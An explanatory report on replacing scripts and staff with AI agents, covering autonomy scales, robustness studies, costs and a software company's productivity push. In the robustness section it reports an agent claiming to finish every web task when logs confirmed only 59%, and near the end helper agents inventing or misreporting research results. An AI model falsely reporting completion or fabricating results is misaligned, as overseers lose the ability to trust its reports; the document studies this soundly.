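# Agentification: what organisations gain and lose by handing control to AI agents

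## What is handed over when an agent takes over a process

Agentification means handing a process that people or fixed software used to run to AI agents, which choose their own steps. An AI agent here is a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, connected to tools such as a search function, a customer database or a payment system. It acts, observes the result and decides what to do next, repeatedly, until the work ends. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) gives the example of a bank that passes loan approval to an agent while the rest of its operations carry on as before. The paper calls current practice ad hoc because organisations convert single pieces of a longer process without studying how the change affects the pieces around them.

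The term "agentification" predates language models. In *Agent-oriented programming*, a name he had coined in 1989, Shoham (1993) proposed writing software as a society of communicating agents, each with an internal state that the programmer describes as beliefs, commitments and capabilities. He used "agentification" to mean turning an arbitrary device into a programmable agent. Cars, cameras, digital watches and spreadsheets have no built-in beliefs, so a translator, the "agentifier", would take a description of the machine and produce a program that describes it as an agent. Shoham did not claim to have built an agentifier, and he wondered where in a camera the beliefs would be.

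Shoham saw agenthood as a way of looking at a machine. He wrote that one could coherently treat a light switch as an agent, though nobody would gain anything by doing so. Present-day agentification also moves the power to choose the next step from a person or a developer to a model.

### One refund, three ways

A customer of an invented online shop wants a refund for a kettle that arrived with a cracked lid. The shop refunds faulty goods within 30 days of delivery, and staff must look at any request above £100.

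When the process runs as a script, it starts from a web form. Software looks up the order number, compares the delivery date with today's, checks the price against the limit, sends the payment instruction and emails a standard message. Any case that fails a check goes to a member of staff. Offices commonly do this with robotic process automation (RPA), which *The Integrator Advantage* (2026) describes as executing predefined steps against relatively stable interfaces. The developer chose every action months before the customer bought the kettle. If she types her order number into the comments box, the script stops because the order number field is empty.

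If the customer writes an ordinary email instead, a language model reads it and returns the order number, the item and the reason for the complaint, and the same fixed code takes over from there. This is a workflow, a process whose designers fix the order of steps even if a model performs some of them. In *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent Systems*, Weber (2026) found that many established RPA platforms now offer building blocks of this kind, which draft replies to customers, summarise messages or route them to the right staff. The model's answer can affect which branch the code takes, since "damaged" and "changed my mind" lead to different checks, but the developer defined all the branches and the order of the steps.

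When an agent runs the process, it starts with a goal and a list of tools. The shop instructs the model to settle the request in line with the refund policy, and lets it search orders, open photographs, query the courier, write to the customer, issue a refund or pass the case to staff. The email contains no order number, so the agent searches by email address and finds two kettles. It opens the photograph and matches the colour. The kettle was delivered 33 days ago, which is outside the limit, but the customer mentions that she first wrote a week ago, so the agent looks for the earlier message. After each result, the model chooses the next action. The developer picked the tools and wrote the instructions, but nobody specified this sequence of steps, and a second run on the same email might query the courier first or refuse the request.

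Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, draws the same distinction between workflows and agents. A workflow runs models and tools through predefined code paths, while in an agent the model directs its own process and tool use.

The UK Government's *Agentic AI*, a guidance document that works through an online order in much the same way, acknowledges that developers could add branches to conventional code so that it also compares prices, back-orders missing items and offers different delivery dates. However, each addition makes the code more complex and harder to maintain. An agent need not reach any outcome that a script could not, but it removes the need for somebody to foresee each case and write it down first.

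### How the loop works

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), counts a system as an agent only if it runs in a loop of planning how to make progress, acting with the available tools and observing the outcome. Weber applies the word more broadly, to any component that takes a prompt and returns a response, with or without tools, and notes that the field has not settled its terms. The narrower sense is the useful one here because a system needs the loop to change course.

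In the refund case, each turn of the loop begins with the software around the model gathering the context (the shop's instructions, the email, everything found so far) and sending it to the model as text. The model writes back a request to use a tool, for instance an order search with the customer's address filled in. The software runs the search and adds the result to the context. It then sends the full context to the model again, and the model writes its next request.

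A language model can only produce text, so it cannot issue a refund itself. Weber points out that the surrounding system executes the model's request and holds the credentials. Reid and colleagues call this software the harness and note that it may include approval checkpoints. Ordinary software therefore always sits between the model's choice of an action and the action itself, and the organisation can set that software to carry out the request, reject it or hold it for a person.

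The loop also explains why a mistake by an agent has different effects from a mistake in a script. Each turn builds on the text of the turns before. If the agent picks the wrong kettle on its second turn, every later check concerns the wrong order, though each may look sensible. Huo and colleagues describe single flawed steps that cascade in this way and become visible only at the end of the run, which often exceeds 40 steps when the agent is trying to resolve a software issue.

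### Choice, permission and the judgement that the job is done

Handing a process over to an agent involves at least three decisions: who chooses the steps, what the agent may do to real accounts and records, and who judges whether the work is finished. An organisation can give the agent control of any one of these without the others.

Every script has permission to act but no choice about what to do next. Schulz, Buchaim and colleagues (2026), in *Performance, Scalability and Maintenance*, automated a Brazilian physician's retrieval of mammography and ultrasound reports from a laboratory's website, once with an RPA script and once with an agent. Both versions logged in with the physician's own credentials, with her authorisation, so the script had the same access to the laboratory's system as the agent. The agent's choices were also limited, because the team had both versions follow the same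 nine-step flow, from reading the list of patients to updating the spreadsheet.

The shop can just as easily give its agent choice without permission. It could let the agent investigate in any order, with read-only access, and send a recommendation to a clerk who makes the payment. Shoham's paper includes an example of withheld permission, in an airline scenario adapted from John McCarthy. A passenger asks a program acting as a clerk for a second booking that conflicts with the first. The program is not allowed to double-book, so it asks its human supervisor for permission, and the supervisor refuses.

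An agent's authority is what it is permitted to do, which differs from what it is able to do whenever limits are written down but not enforced. If a shop's instructions forbid refunds above £100 but the payment tool accepts any amount, the agent can issue larger refunds without the authority to do so.

The judgement that the job is done gets less attention than it deserves. A script ends after its last instruction. Weber describes the standard agent loop, reason-and-act, as repeating until the agent judges the task complete. The model therefore also determines how many model calls a case takes. A designer can hand over this judgement alone, without letting the model choose the steps or handle any money. For example, fixed code can have a model draft a reply and assess whether it is good enough, repeating both steps until the model approves the draft. A designer can also withhold the judgement.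 In programming, where software can check the output, an agent may choose its own steps while automated tests determine whether the work is finished. Refunds have no such test, because the record can show that the shop paid but not that it treated the customer fairly. Somebody therefore has to check, or the shop has to rely on the agent's own assessment.

Autonomy is how far an agent decides and acts without a person's involvement. Control is people's ability to set limits on an agent, steer it, stop it and undo what it did. Human agency is people's wider capacity to set the aims, make the decisions that matter and contest outcomes. A shop manager who can switch the refund agent off at any moment has some control. Even with that control, staff and customer have both lost agency if no one at the shop still decides what counts as a fair exception to the 30-day rule and the customer with the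 cracked kettle cannot find a person able to reconsider the case.

### Two scales of autonomy

*AI Agents Are Here. What Now?* (2025), from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, rates systems from zero to four stars by how far the model determines the flow of the program. The right-hand column below applies these ratings to the refund.

| Stars | What the model determines | At the shop |
|---|---|---|
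| 0 | Nothing about the program's flow | The model words the apology, fixed code sends it |
| 1 | Which of the developer's paths runs | The model sorts the email into "damaged", "late" or "unwanted" |
| 2 | How a function runs: which tool, with which inputs | The model selects the order search and fills in the number |
| 3 | Which step comes next, and whether to continue | The refund agent described above |
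| 4 | New code, which the system then runs | The agent writes its own program to query the order database |

A developer can determine this rating from the code, which is its great practical advantage. But the rating doesn't reflect the consequences of what a system does. A one-star system that sorts emails onto a path called "pay immediately" moves money based on one word from a model, while a three-star agent with read-only access moves none. The rating also doesn't reflect supervision, so the refund agent keeps its three stars whether or not a clerk approves every payment. Hugging Face does list other dimensions on which agents vary, including tools, and offers the table as one example of a scale.

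*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay by Feng and colleagues, defines autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to act without user involvement, and names five levels after the user's role. At level 1, the user is an operator, who plans the work and calls on the agent for help. At level 2, the user is a collaborator, who shares the planning and the work with the agent and can take over at any time. At level 3, the user is a consultant, who gives feedback and can pause the agent or ask for changes, but may have no way to take over. At level 4, the user is an approver, whom the agent contacts only when it meets a problem it can't solve, such as a missing password or an action that needs a signature. At level 5, the user is an observer, who has a log to read and an emergency off switch. A refund agent that needs a signature for refunds above £100 is at level 4. If the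 organisation removes that requirement and every other way for staff to intervene except the off switch, the agent moves to level 5, even though its model and tools are the same.

The essay's main argument is that autonomy is a design decision, so a very capable agent can run at a low level of autonomy and a weak one at a high level. The essay also treats access to tools separately from autonomy, and calls it "agency". An agent that can use only a calculator but runs all day unsupervised has high autonomy and low agency.

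The essay means its autonomy scale to exclude capability, but its proposed method for measuring autonomy is slightly at odds with this. An evaluator runs the agent on a set of tasks without help, then gradually increases user involvement until the agent passes a chosen score. The evaluator assigns the autonomy level based on how much help the agent needed, which depends on how capable the agent is.

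The scale has a larger gap for organisations, because the essay defines a user as whoever issues the initial request, and that may be another AI agent. If a level 4 agent's approver is a second agent, no person is involved. At the shop, the customer makes the request, so she is arguably the user, and the levels then describe her role rather than that of the staff who are responsible for the result. The scale also describes only the role that the design assigns, not how carefully anyone performs it, and the essay lists meaningless rubber-stamping among its open questions.

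Neither scale is enough for a manager to judge how much damage an agent could do. The manager also has to know what authority the agent has and whether anyone can reverse its actions.

### The exchange

Organisations hope to gain robustness (the process keeps working when the email has no order number), efficiency (less time or money per case) and quality (better outcomes). They lose consistency, since two customers with the same cracked kettle may get different answers; predictability, since nobody can say beforehand which steps the agent will take; and human agency. Both the gains and the losses arise because no one fixed the steps in advance. The UK Government lists adaptability among the benefits of agents and varying output among the risks, and warns that the variation is worst in edge cases and where data are sparse. Those are often the cases that made a script look inadequate. Hugging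 Face makes a similar observation about safety, where the risks grow out of the benefit of not having to predict every action, and therefore recommends against building fully autonomous agents. The gains are also not guaranteed, since people can lose the time they saved to finding and fixing an agent's errors.

### How far organisations have gone

In mid-2026 Reid and colleagues consulted online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups that sell agents. They found commercial agents appearing in most industry sectors. Working practices were still unsettled, but two patterns dominated. Inside organisations, agents help staff with work that a person or a test can check afterwards, such as code and research. For customers, organisations mostly deploy narrow agents under strict limits, to extract information from documents or answer queries using a handbook. These are impressions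 from a selection of firms, so they cannot be used to estimate what percentage of organisations use agents at scale.

The firmest numbers concern how much freedom deployed agents have. In *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), 16 of 20 case studies used structured workflows that practitioners had laid out beforehand. In one of the cases, the agent looks up coverage, reviews medical necessity and identifies risks in a fixed order, but chooses how to complete each step. In an accompanying survey, 68% of deployed agents ran fewer than ten steps before a person had to step in. The sample of case studies is small, the data date from 2025 or earlier, and the study covers systems already in production, so it cannot show how many organisations have no agents in production.

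## Robustness to change: agents compared with fixed scripts

Organisations often consider replacing a script with an agent because the script keeps breaking. A script breaks when something it relies on changes and its developer hasn't written a step to handle the new situation.

A script that presses a button on a web page may identify it with a selector, a short expression that picks out one element in the page's code, such as the element named "submit-btn". If the site's owner renames that element, the selector matches nothing and the script stops, even though the button looks the same to a person. Other scripts identify a button by its position. *AutoRPA* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of clicking element number 2 or a fixed point on the screen, and notes that even a slight change of layout can break both. Such a script may keep running and press the wrong button, for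 example if the owner puts a new "Cancel" button in second place.

Scripts can also go wrong when the layout of a file changes. If a script reads prices from the third column of a supplier's spreadsheet and the supplier inserts a column of weights there, the script will read the weights as prices. An exception is a case the script has no branch for, such as an advertisement that covers the search box, or a customer who wants to return one kettle out of two.

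Developers can build some recovery into a fixed script. For their comparison on a Brazilian laboratory's website, Schulz and colleagues gave the script four ways to get a report as a PDF, from downloading the file directly to printing the web page. The script tried them in turn until one worked. But it could recover only from failures the developers had foreseen, in ways they had already written.

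### How an agent recovers

An agent may recover from a change that nobody foresaw, because the software around the model sends it the current page after every action. Suppose the laboratory moves its reports from a "Results" tab to a menu called "Documents". The agent tries to click "Results", and the software returns an error. The model then receives the error and the current page, which includes the word "Documents". It can infer that the reports may be there, open the menu and check for the patient's name. If the menu contains only invoices, it can go back and try something else.

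*Autonomous Intelligent Agents for Natural-Language-Driven Web Execution with Integrated Security Assurance* (2026), which describes a system for testing websites, reports that its agent recovered in this way from 67% of the errors that would have stopped a fixed script.

In *Affora*, a set of design rules for websites that both people and agents use, Gao (2026) found that agents recovered from errors better when the error message stated the remedy. But an agent can only recover if it notices that something went wrong. When a script stops, somebody at least finds out that the work is not done, whereas an agent may wrongly report that it has finished. For *WebPageBench*, Emelyanov, Tikhonova and colleagues (2026) built six mock websites that log every completed step, and compared the logs with the agents' claims to have finished. One agent reported finishing every task, but the logs confirmed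 only 59%.

### Surviving a change and ignoring a difference

Robustness here means both coping with a changed environment and ignoring irrelevant differences. An agent shows the first ability when it finds reports that are now listed under "Documents". It shows the second when a customer gets the same refund whether she writes "the lid was cracked on arrival" or "my kettle came with a broken lid". Scripts tend to be strong where agents are weak. A script that reads only the order number and the date is unaffected by the customer's phrasing, but it stops if somebody renames the date field.

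Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measured both abilities in 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The models worked through 165 general assistant tasks and 26 simulated airline customer-service tasks. The researchers then repeated the tasks with tools that failed at random with a probability of 20%, with altered formats (different field names and date styles, for example), and with five rewordings of each instruction. They scored each kind of disturbance as

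robustness = min(accuracy with the disturbance ÷ normal accuracy, 1).

Most models scored close to 1 when tools failed or formats changed. Scores varied widely between models when instructions were reworded, and the newest models did only modestly better. The researchers call it counterintuitive that models handled real technical failures better than changes in phrasing.

The score is a ratio, so an agent that fails 70% of its tasks both with and without the disturbance gets a perfect 1. It also compares only totals, so an agent could refuse one customer under the original wording and a different customer under the new wording without changing its score. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only some of the changes agents meet in practice, and a renamed field is mild compared with a redesigned website.

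### Two direct comparisons

Schulz and colleagues tested their script and agent on one laboratory portal, using 71 eligible mammography and ultrasound reports for 69 patients. Both processed the same patients on the same days, then again a week later. The results combine both rounds.

| | Script | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions to collect or leave a document (accuracy) | 98.90% | 96.49% |
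| Eligible reports collected (recall) | 100% | 96.48% |
| Collected documents that were eligible (precision) | 96.60% | 92.57% |
| Time per patient | 16.07 s | 207.21 s |
| Cost per report | $0.030 | $0.187 |

Out of 456 decisions, the script got 5 wrong and the agent 16. All of the script's errors were downloads it should not have made. The team traced them to a bug that made the script read the wrong part of the page, and fixed it.

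The agent's recall was 92.96% in the first round, when it missed five reports, and 100% in the second. Calculations from the published percentages show that the agent made 12 wrong decisions in the first round and 4 in the second, while the script made 3 in one round and 2 in the other. Both rounds used the same patients and criteria, and the researchers left the cause of the variation to future work.

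The portal's layout never changed during the trial, so, as Schulz and colleagues point out, the trial did not test the agent's supposed advantage in handling change. They measured what is lost by using an agent while the layout stays the same. They also used a small model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-lite, and a stronger one might miss fewer reports at a different cost and speed.

The paper reports a "complete download rate" of 100% for both versions, defined as the share of registered patients for whom the system collected every expected report. This is hard to accept, because an agent that missed five reports in the first round cannot have reached 100% in that round. The figure could be right if a patient counted as complete after either round, but the definition doesn't mention this. The paper's conclusion that script and agent were equally reliable at completing the work relies on this rate, so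 the recall figures are a better guide to reliability.

In *Are LLM Agents the New RPA?*, Průcha, Matoušková and Strnad (2025) compared scripts built in UiPath, a widely used RPA product, with an Anthropic agent that runs on Claude Sonnet 4 and operates a computer through screenshots. They used three exercises from a website where RPA developers practise.

| Task | Script | Agent | Time to build (script / agent) |
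|---|---|---|---|
| Copy a spreadsheet into a web form whose layout changes every round | 10 of 10 runs, 139.8 s | 0 of 1 | about 40 min / never completed |
| Watch a share price and report when it falls below $70 | 10 of 10, 53.9 s | 9 of 10, 109.8 s | about 38 min / 10 min |
| Extract the details of four invoices | 10 of 10, 20 s | 6 of 10, 202.8 s | about 240 min / 15 min |

The script was faster on both tasks that the agent could finish, and the differences were statistically significant. It also succeeded more often, but with only ten runs each, that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.087 for the invoices). The agent was much quicker to build, although the build times come from one developer who built each script once, and the 240-minute build time includes an hour of studying documentation and an hour lost to a formatting error. On the invoice task, the agent sometimes opened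 an office program it did not need, and the run then usually failed.

The task with the shifting form comes closest to a test of robustness, and the script passed it every time. Its developer knew that the fields would move, and a script can handle this if it finds each field by something that moves with it, such as a label. The agent also found the right fields until its application froze, so the shifting layout does not seem to have caused its failure. Průcha and colleagues conclude that agents adapt more flexibly to changing interfaces, but their evidence is a single run that never finished. The task also did not include a change that the script's developer had not foreseen, which is where an agent ought to have the advantage.

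### Changing the interface on purpose

Other researchers have built websites and apps that they can alter while keeping the task the same. In *OpenApps*, Ullrich, Su and colleagues at Meta (2025) ran seven agents more than 10,000 times on six simple apps, with easy tasks such as adding milk to a to-do list. Results were fairly stable within one version of an app, but for many agents the success rate varied by more than 50% between versions. In the most extreme case, the success rate of the small model Kimi-VL-3B fell from 63% to 4%. Some versions changed only the app's appearance, with a dark theme or an ornate font, but others had German text, misleading descriptions or text written to confuse the agent.

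An agent's robustness to changes in a site seems to depend heavily on how it perceives the page. In *TimeWarp*, Ishmam and Marino (2026) recreated an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop in six versions each, modelled on different eras of the web. When one small open model read the page's code, it completed between 20.4% and 27.8% of tasks, depending on the version. When it worked from screenshots with numbered markers, it completed between 2.6% and 21.4%. Ishmam and Marino suggest that a site's appearance changes more over the years than its code does.

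Training an agent on one interface can make it more like a fixed script. In one study, a model trained on the oldest version of an interface scored 23.0% on that version but only 9.7% on the one that resembles today's web, where the same model had scored 18.8% without the training. Training on five versions raised its score to about 30% on all of them and on a sixth it had never seen. An organisation that trains an agent on its current systems may therefore lose some of the adaptability it wanted. The models tested were all small open models that scored far below the human baseline of about 97%, so the results are weak evidence of how the strongest agents would do.

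Gao gave five page components sixteen visual themes and six layouts but left the machine-readable structure unchanged, and agents that read that structure still completed 99.5% of tasks. When he built the same sixty components with different standard toolkits, success ranged from 91% with plain web code to 68% with the worst toolkit. A complete restyling may therefore leave an agent unaffected, while a change of toolkit that staff barely notice may make it fail. These results come from a single independent researcher and need repeating.

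Emelyanov and colleagues have the cleanest design. They can swap one control for another, such as a pop-up calendar for a typed date, while keeping the instructions and the test of success the same. Their published results don't separate the altered tasks from the originals, so they don't yet show how much the swap matters.

None of these four teams tested a script against the same changes. A script would work as before if its selectors still matched, but if one did not, it would probably fail every time until somebody repaired it. An agent is more likely to succeed less often, which can be better than a complete stop but is harder to notice.

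### When the agent's extra cost pays off

Suppose, generously, that the agent survives every change to the laboratory portal. It then costs $0.187 − $0.030 = $0.157 more per report than the script, and it saves the cost of a repair each time the script would have broken. If a repair costs $500 (an assumed figure) and the script processes N reports between breaks, the agent is cheaper when

0.157 × N < 500, or N < about 3,185.

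The script therefore has to break more often than once in about 3,185 reports. How long that takes depends on volume.

| Reports per month | The agent is cheaper if the script breaks at least once every |
|---|---|
| 100 | 32 months |
| 1,000 | 3 months |
| 10,000 | 10 days |

The agent looks best for small jobs on websites that change. Using it instead of the script to collect all 71 reports once costs about $11 more, far less than a single repair to the script. For a large insurer that collects thousands of reports a week, the script is the better choice unless the portal is very unstable.

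The calculation leaves out a good deal. If the agent survives only two changes in three, it saves less, and the threshold falls to about 2,120 reports. The agent also made 11 more wrong decisions than the script over 142 reports. If finding and correcting each one cost only $2, and a missed mammography report could cost far more, the agent's extra cost per report would almost double and the threshold would drop to about 1,600.

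The calculation leaves out other factors that favour the agent. The agent took less time to build in the trials by Průcha and colleagues, and a broken script also holds up work until a developer is free. But the agent took 13 times as long per patient, which matters if a doctor is waiting. The calculation also ignores the cost of checking either system's output, and the $0.157 figure comes from one small model at the prices of the time.

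The comparison depends most on the assumed $500 cost of repairing the script. If an agent could repair it for $5, running an agent on every report would cost less only if the script broke more often than once in 32 reports.

### Mixed designs

An organisation can combine agents with fixed scripts. In the agent that Schulz and colleagues built, the model navigated the portal while fixed code filtered the exams, captured the PDF and checked for duplicates. They instructed the model not to extract reports itself, because that was slow and used up much of the budget for model calls. Fixed code leaves fewer places where a model can go wrong, but it also brings back some of the script's fragility. If the laboratory changed the standard phrases that the code uses to recognise unwanted letters, the agent would still navigate correctly but might collect the wrong documents.

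An agent can also write the script. In the system by Chen and colleagues, an agent first works through an example task. A second model rewrites each action so that it finds its target by meaning, for example an editable field labelled "password" instead of element number 2. A third model turns the result into a program, which the system tries on the example tasks. If the program fails, the agent takes over at the point of failure, and the system uses its solution to improve the program. The researchers tested this with GPT-5 on 116 kinds of task in Android apps.

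| | Success | Time per task | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent every time | 74.1% | 8.57 min | 142,500 |
| Generated script only | 70.7% | 2.72 min | 6,200 |
| Generated script, with the agent where no script passed its checks | 75.9% | 4.35 min | 30,600 |

The success rates differ by two to six tasks out of 116, so the main gain is in using fewer tokens. The token counts exclude the work of building the scripts, which requires several examples of each task and a reliable way to tell whether an attempt succeeded. The tests varied the tasks but not the design of the apps, so they do not show whether the scripts would still work after a redesign.

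Several related systems save an agent's work for reuse. *Good to Go* (2026) describes one that records a single agent run and replays it as fixed steps, replacing the details that vary and using a fallback if the replay fails. In *Agentic Compilation* (2026), a model writes a fixed workflow once, so model costs don't grow with the number of runs, but the design has not yet been put through the standard tests for web agents. Such savings need to be checked in live use. *Activity Frames* (2026) estimates that giving an agent a ready-made plan for a recurring routine would save 83.3% of its tokens, but the saving was about 14% in the one live comparison it reports.

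Letting an agent repair scripts unsupervised is riskier than the $5 example suggests. *Practical Limits of Autonomous Test Repair* (2026) covers 300 reports from a company's software-testing system, in which the agent sometimes wrote code for page elements that did not exist, guessing their names from what such elements are usually called. Most of these guesses made the script time out, but a wrong guess can also make a script act on the wrong element without warning. A repaired script therefore needs to be tried on test data before it runs on real records.

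The remaining option is to call the model only for exceptions. *Graph-Based Self-Healing Tool Routing for Cost-Efficient LLM Agents* (2026) describes a system in which ordinary code handles a failed tool by switching to the next cheapest route to the goal, and calls the model only when no route is left. According to the paper, a standard agent needs three to five model calls to get around each failure.

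For the laboratory reports, a script with an agent as backup looks better than either alone. The clinic would pay only the cost of the script while the portal stayed the same. After a redesign, it would pay the cost of the agent until somebody fixed the script, but the work would continue. However, the agent steps in only if the script's failure is detected. A script that presses the wrong button and carries on doesn't trigger the agent, so the developer has to add checks on the result, such as whether the downloaded document has the right patient's name.

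## Speed, cost and output quality

An agent is slower and more expensive than a script, but faster and cheaper than a person. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2025) compared four AI agents with 48 freelancers on 16 computer tasks, such as checking attendance data and designing a company's landing page. Three freelancers did each task. On the tasks that both agents and freelancers completed successfully, the agents took 88.3% less time. The freelancers charged an average of $24.79 per task, while the estimated costs for two of the agents were $0.94 and $2.39.

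The agents' success rates were also 32.5% to 49.5% lower than the freelancers', and the $0.94 covers only the attempt, not checking whether it succeeded. Current models would probably fail less often than these 2025 ones, but somebody would still have to check their work.

### Where agents save time and where people spend it again

For most of the time a customer waits for a refund, nobody is working on it. If she emails a kettle shop at nine on Friday evening, her message sits for 60 hours until a clerk arrives on Monday and deals with it in ten minutes. An agent starts at once. The shop can also run 50 copies of the agent the morning after a bad batch of kettles goes out, when it could not find 50 extra clerks. But if a clerk has to approve every payment, the customer still waits until Monday, and the agent only saves the clerk a few minutes.

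The model calls can cost more than the price of a single call suggests, because the model receives the full context again on every turn. If each turn adds the same amount of text, t, a run of n turns sends

t + 2t + … + nt = t × n(n + 1) ÷ 2.

An agent that takes twice as many turns can cost almost four times as much, because each turn resends the full history to the model. If each turn adds t tokens, ten turns send 55t tokens in total and twenty turns send 210t. Many providers charge less for text that the model has already processed, which reduces the difference.

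People then spend time checking the work, correcting it and handling the cases the agent could not finish. Wang and colleagues saw this among their freelancers, who could use any tools they liked. Those who gave AI a single step of the task worked 24.3% faster than those who used no AI, while those who gave it the whole task worked 17.7% slower, partly because they spent so long checking and debugging. The evidence for the slowdown is weak, because the paper's percentages suggest that only about a dozen freelancers used AI and about three of them handed over the whole task. The researchers also suspect that these people knew less about the work to begin with.

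### The cost of an accepted result

A manager can combine these costs in one figure:

cost per accepted result = (run cost + review cost + rework cost) ÷ share accepted.

The three costs are averages per attempt. The share accepted is the fraction of attempts that the organisation uses, including those it had to correct. Dividing by this share spreads the cost of rejected attempts over the accepted ones.

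Suppose the shop is choosing between a cheap model and a stronger one. Checking a case takes a clerk three minutes and costs £1, and correcting a case costs £3. The clerk has to correct 30% of the cheap model's cases but only 10% of the stronger model's. All the figures are invented.

| | Cheap model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Run | £0.10 | £0.60 |
| Review | £1.00 | £1.00 |
| Rework, averaged over all cases | £0.90 | £0.30 |
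| Total per attempt | £2.00 | £1.90 |
| Share accepted | 80% | 95% |
| Cost per accepted result | £2.50 | £2.00 |

The cheap model costs a sixth as much to run, but each accepted result costs 25% more. Even if the cheap model were free, an accepted result would cost £2.38, because nearly all the money goes on the clerk's time.

The formula suits work where the organisation can discard a failed attempt, such as a draft advertisement. But a shop has to answer every customer, so a clerk must settle the rejected cases. If each of those cases costs £5 to settle, the average cost per customer is £2.00 + 0.20 × £5 = £3.00 with the cheap model and £1.90 + 0.05 × £5 = £2.15 with the stronger one.

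By the same reasoning, the low agent prices in the freelancer study leave money for checking and correction. If a client could use half of the results from the $2.39 agent, each accepted result would cost less than a freelancer's $24.79 as long as checking and correction cost less than about $10 per attempt. This comparison favours the freelancer because it assumes that the freelancer's work needs no checking.

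The formula can also mislead, because a result can be accepted and still be wrong. If the clerk approves every case after a glance, the review cost falls and the share accepted rises, so the figure looks excellent. A manager therefore has to count the mistakes that come to light later, for example through complaints or payments the shop has to reverse.

### A company that set out to double its output

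*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer announced a "2×" target in June 2025. The company aimed to use AI to double engineering productivity within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues can inspect before someone merges it into the shared code. The company put no limit on the use of AI coding tools. It gave the researchers records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

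The company reached its target in the tenth month. Among the 564 developers who were active for at least three months, the average rose from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times the baseline. Some of that rise may have had other causes, since anything that sped up the whole company would also raise the average. He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after starting to use AI with the change among developers whose AI use stayed the same in those months. Their main estimate from this comparison is that AI use multiplied output by 1.46.

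The size of the effect remains uncertain because developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them. The average effect of adoption is about 42% in the researchers' baseline model. It is about 14% and 18% under two methods that compare each adopter only with people who had not yet adopted, and neither estimate is statistically significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues argue that these methods understate a gain that grows with use. In their data, output rose by only about 12% when a developer first adopted AI and doubled after about nine months of use.

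Developers do not seem to have reached the target by splitting their work into smaller pull requests, since the median one grew from 35 to 61 lines. Adoption raised output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, where the increase was not statistically significant.

Spending on Claude Code, the company's main AI coding tool, rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026. Dividing by the number of pull requests gives an increase from roughly $1.60 to roughly $19 each. Even $19 is little compared with an engineer's pay, so the time people spend on reviews matters more.

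The company's total number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The company thus kept its review costs down partly by having people review less, which can lower the cost per accepted result without improving the work. The researchers found no rise in the share of changes that developers later reversed. This is evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but it does not rule out code that is harder to maintain or defects that nobody has noticed yet.

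Public AI projects on GitHub, a site where developers store and share code, show a weaker version of the same pattern. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), people reviewed pull requests with traces of AI less often than other pull requests, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappears after weighting by contributor, which suggests that a few very productive accounts cause most of it.

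### Between writing code and shipping it

After a pull request is merged, more work is needed to turn the code into a product that people use. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) measured how much of the extra activity leads to such products. The researchers combined the GitHub activity of more than 100,000 developers with Microsoft's records of who used which AI tools. They matched each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active developer from the same week one year earlier, when fewer people were using AI. The table shows the combined effect of adopting automatic code completion, agents that work alongside the developer and agents that work alone.

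| Measure | After adoption (before = 1) |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Commits rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. Before a release, somebody has to review the changes, fit them together and decide whether the program is ready for users. Agents have sped up this work much less than they have sped up writing code.

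Demirer and colleagues estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI output and human effort is 0.25. This number describes how easily one input can replace another, and 0.25 is low. A simplified version of their model shows what it implies. Suppose code and human effort both start at 1 and carry equal weight in a single stage of production:

output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × effort⁻³)^(−1/3).

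The exponent −3 comes from 1 − 1 ÷ 0.25. If the amount of code doubles and human effort stays at 1, output rises to 1.21. If it grows tenfold, output rises only to 1.26, and adding more code cannot raise it further. The equal weights are an assumption. The researchers' own model links several such stages, so the gain shrinks again at each one.

The 30% may understate what developers delivered, because a release can contain more than it used to. But data from app stores suggest a modest effect on users. The number of new apps rose on the Apple, Google and Chrome stores and changed little on SourceForge. Total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise on any of the four. Demirer and colleagues cannot tell whether the additional apps are poor or people have not found them yet. Their data exclude software that companies write for their own use. According to MIT Sloan, the researchers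 expect better AI to relieve some of the later bottlenecks.

### How the freedom to choose steps affects quality

Unlike a workflow, which stops once it has performed its steps, an agent can test and revise its output, try another approach or divide the job among several helpers. Whether this improves the result depends on how well the agent can tell good work from bad.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents much of this freedom. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers, one on the personas that language models adopt and one on detecting when the kind of data given to a model for tables has changed. They gave each question to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 for model calls and credit to rent processors. The original authors wrote the questions without hinting at promising approaches, and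 later graded the agents' papers as they would submissions to a leading conference.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and repaired most of what broke. One agent traced repeated crashes on four rented machines to a missing directory. When a new result seemed to overturn its paper's conclusion, the same agent rechecked the statistics and found a mistake. Helper agents invented or misreported results in five cases, and the main agent caught each one. To handle these problems with a fixed workflow, its designer would have had to foresee each of them.

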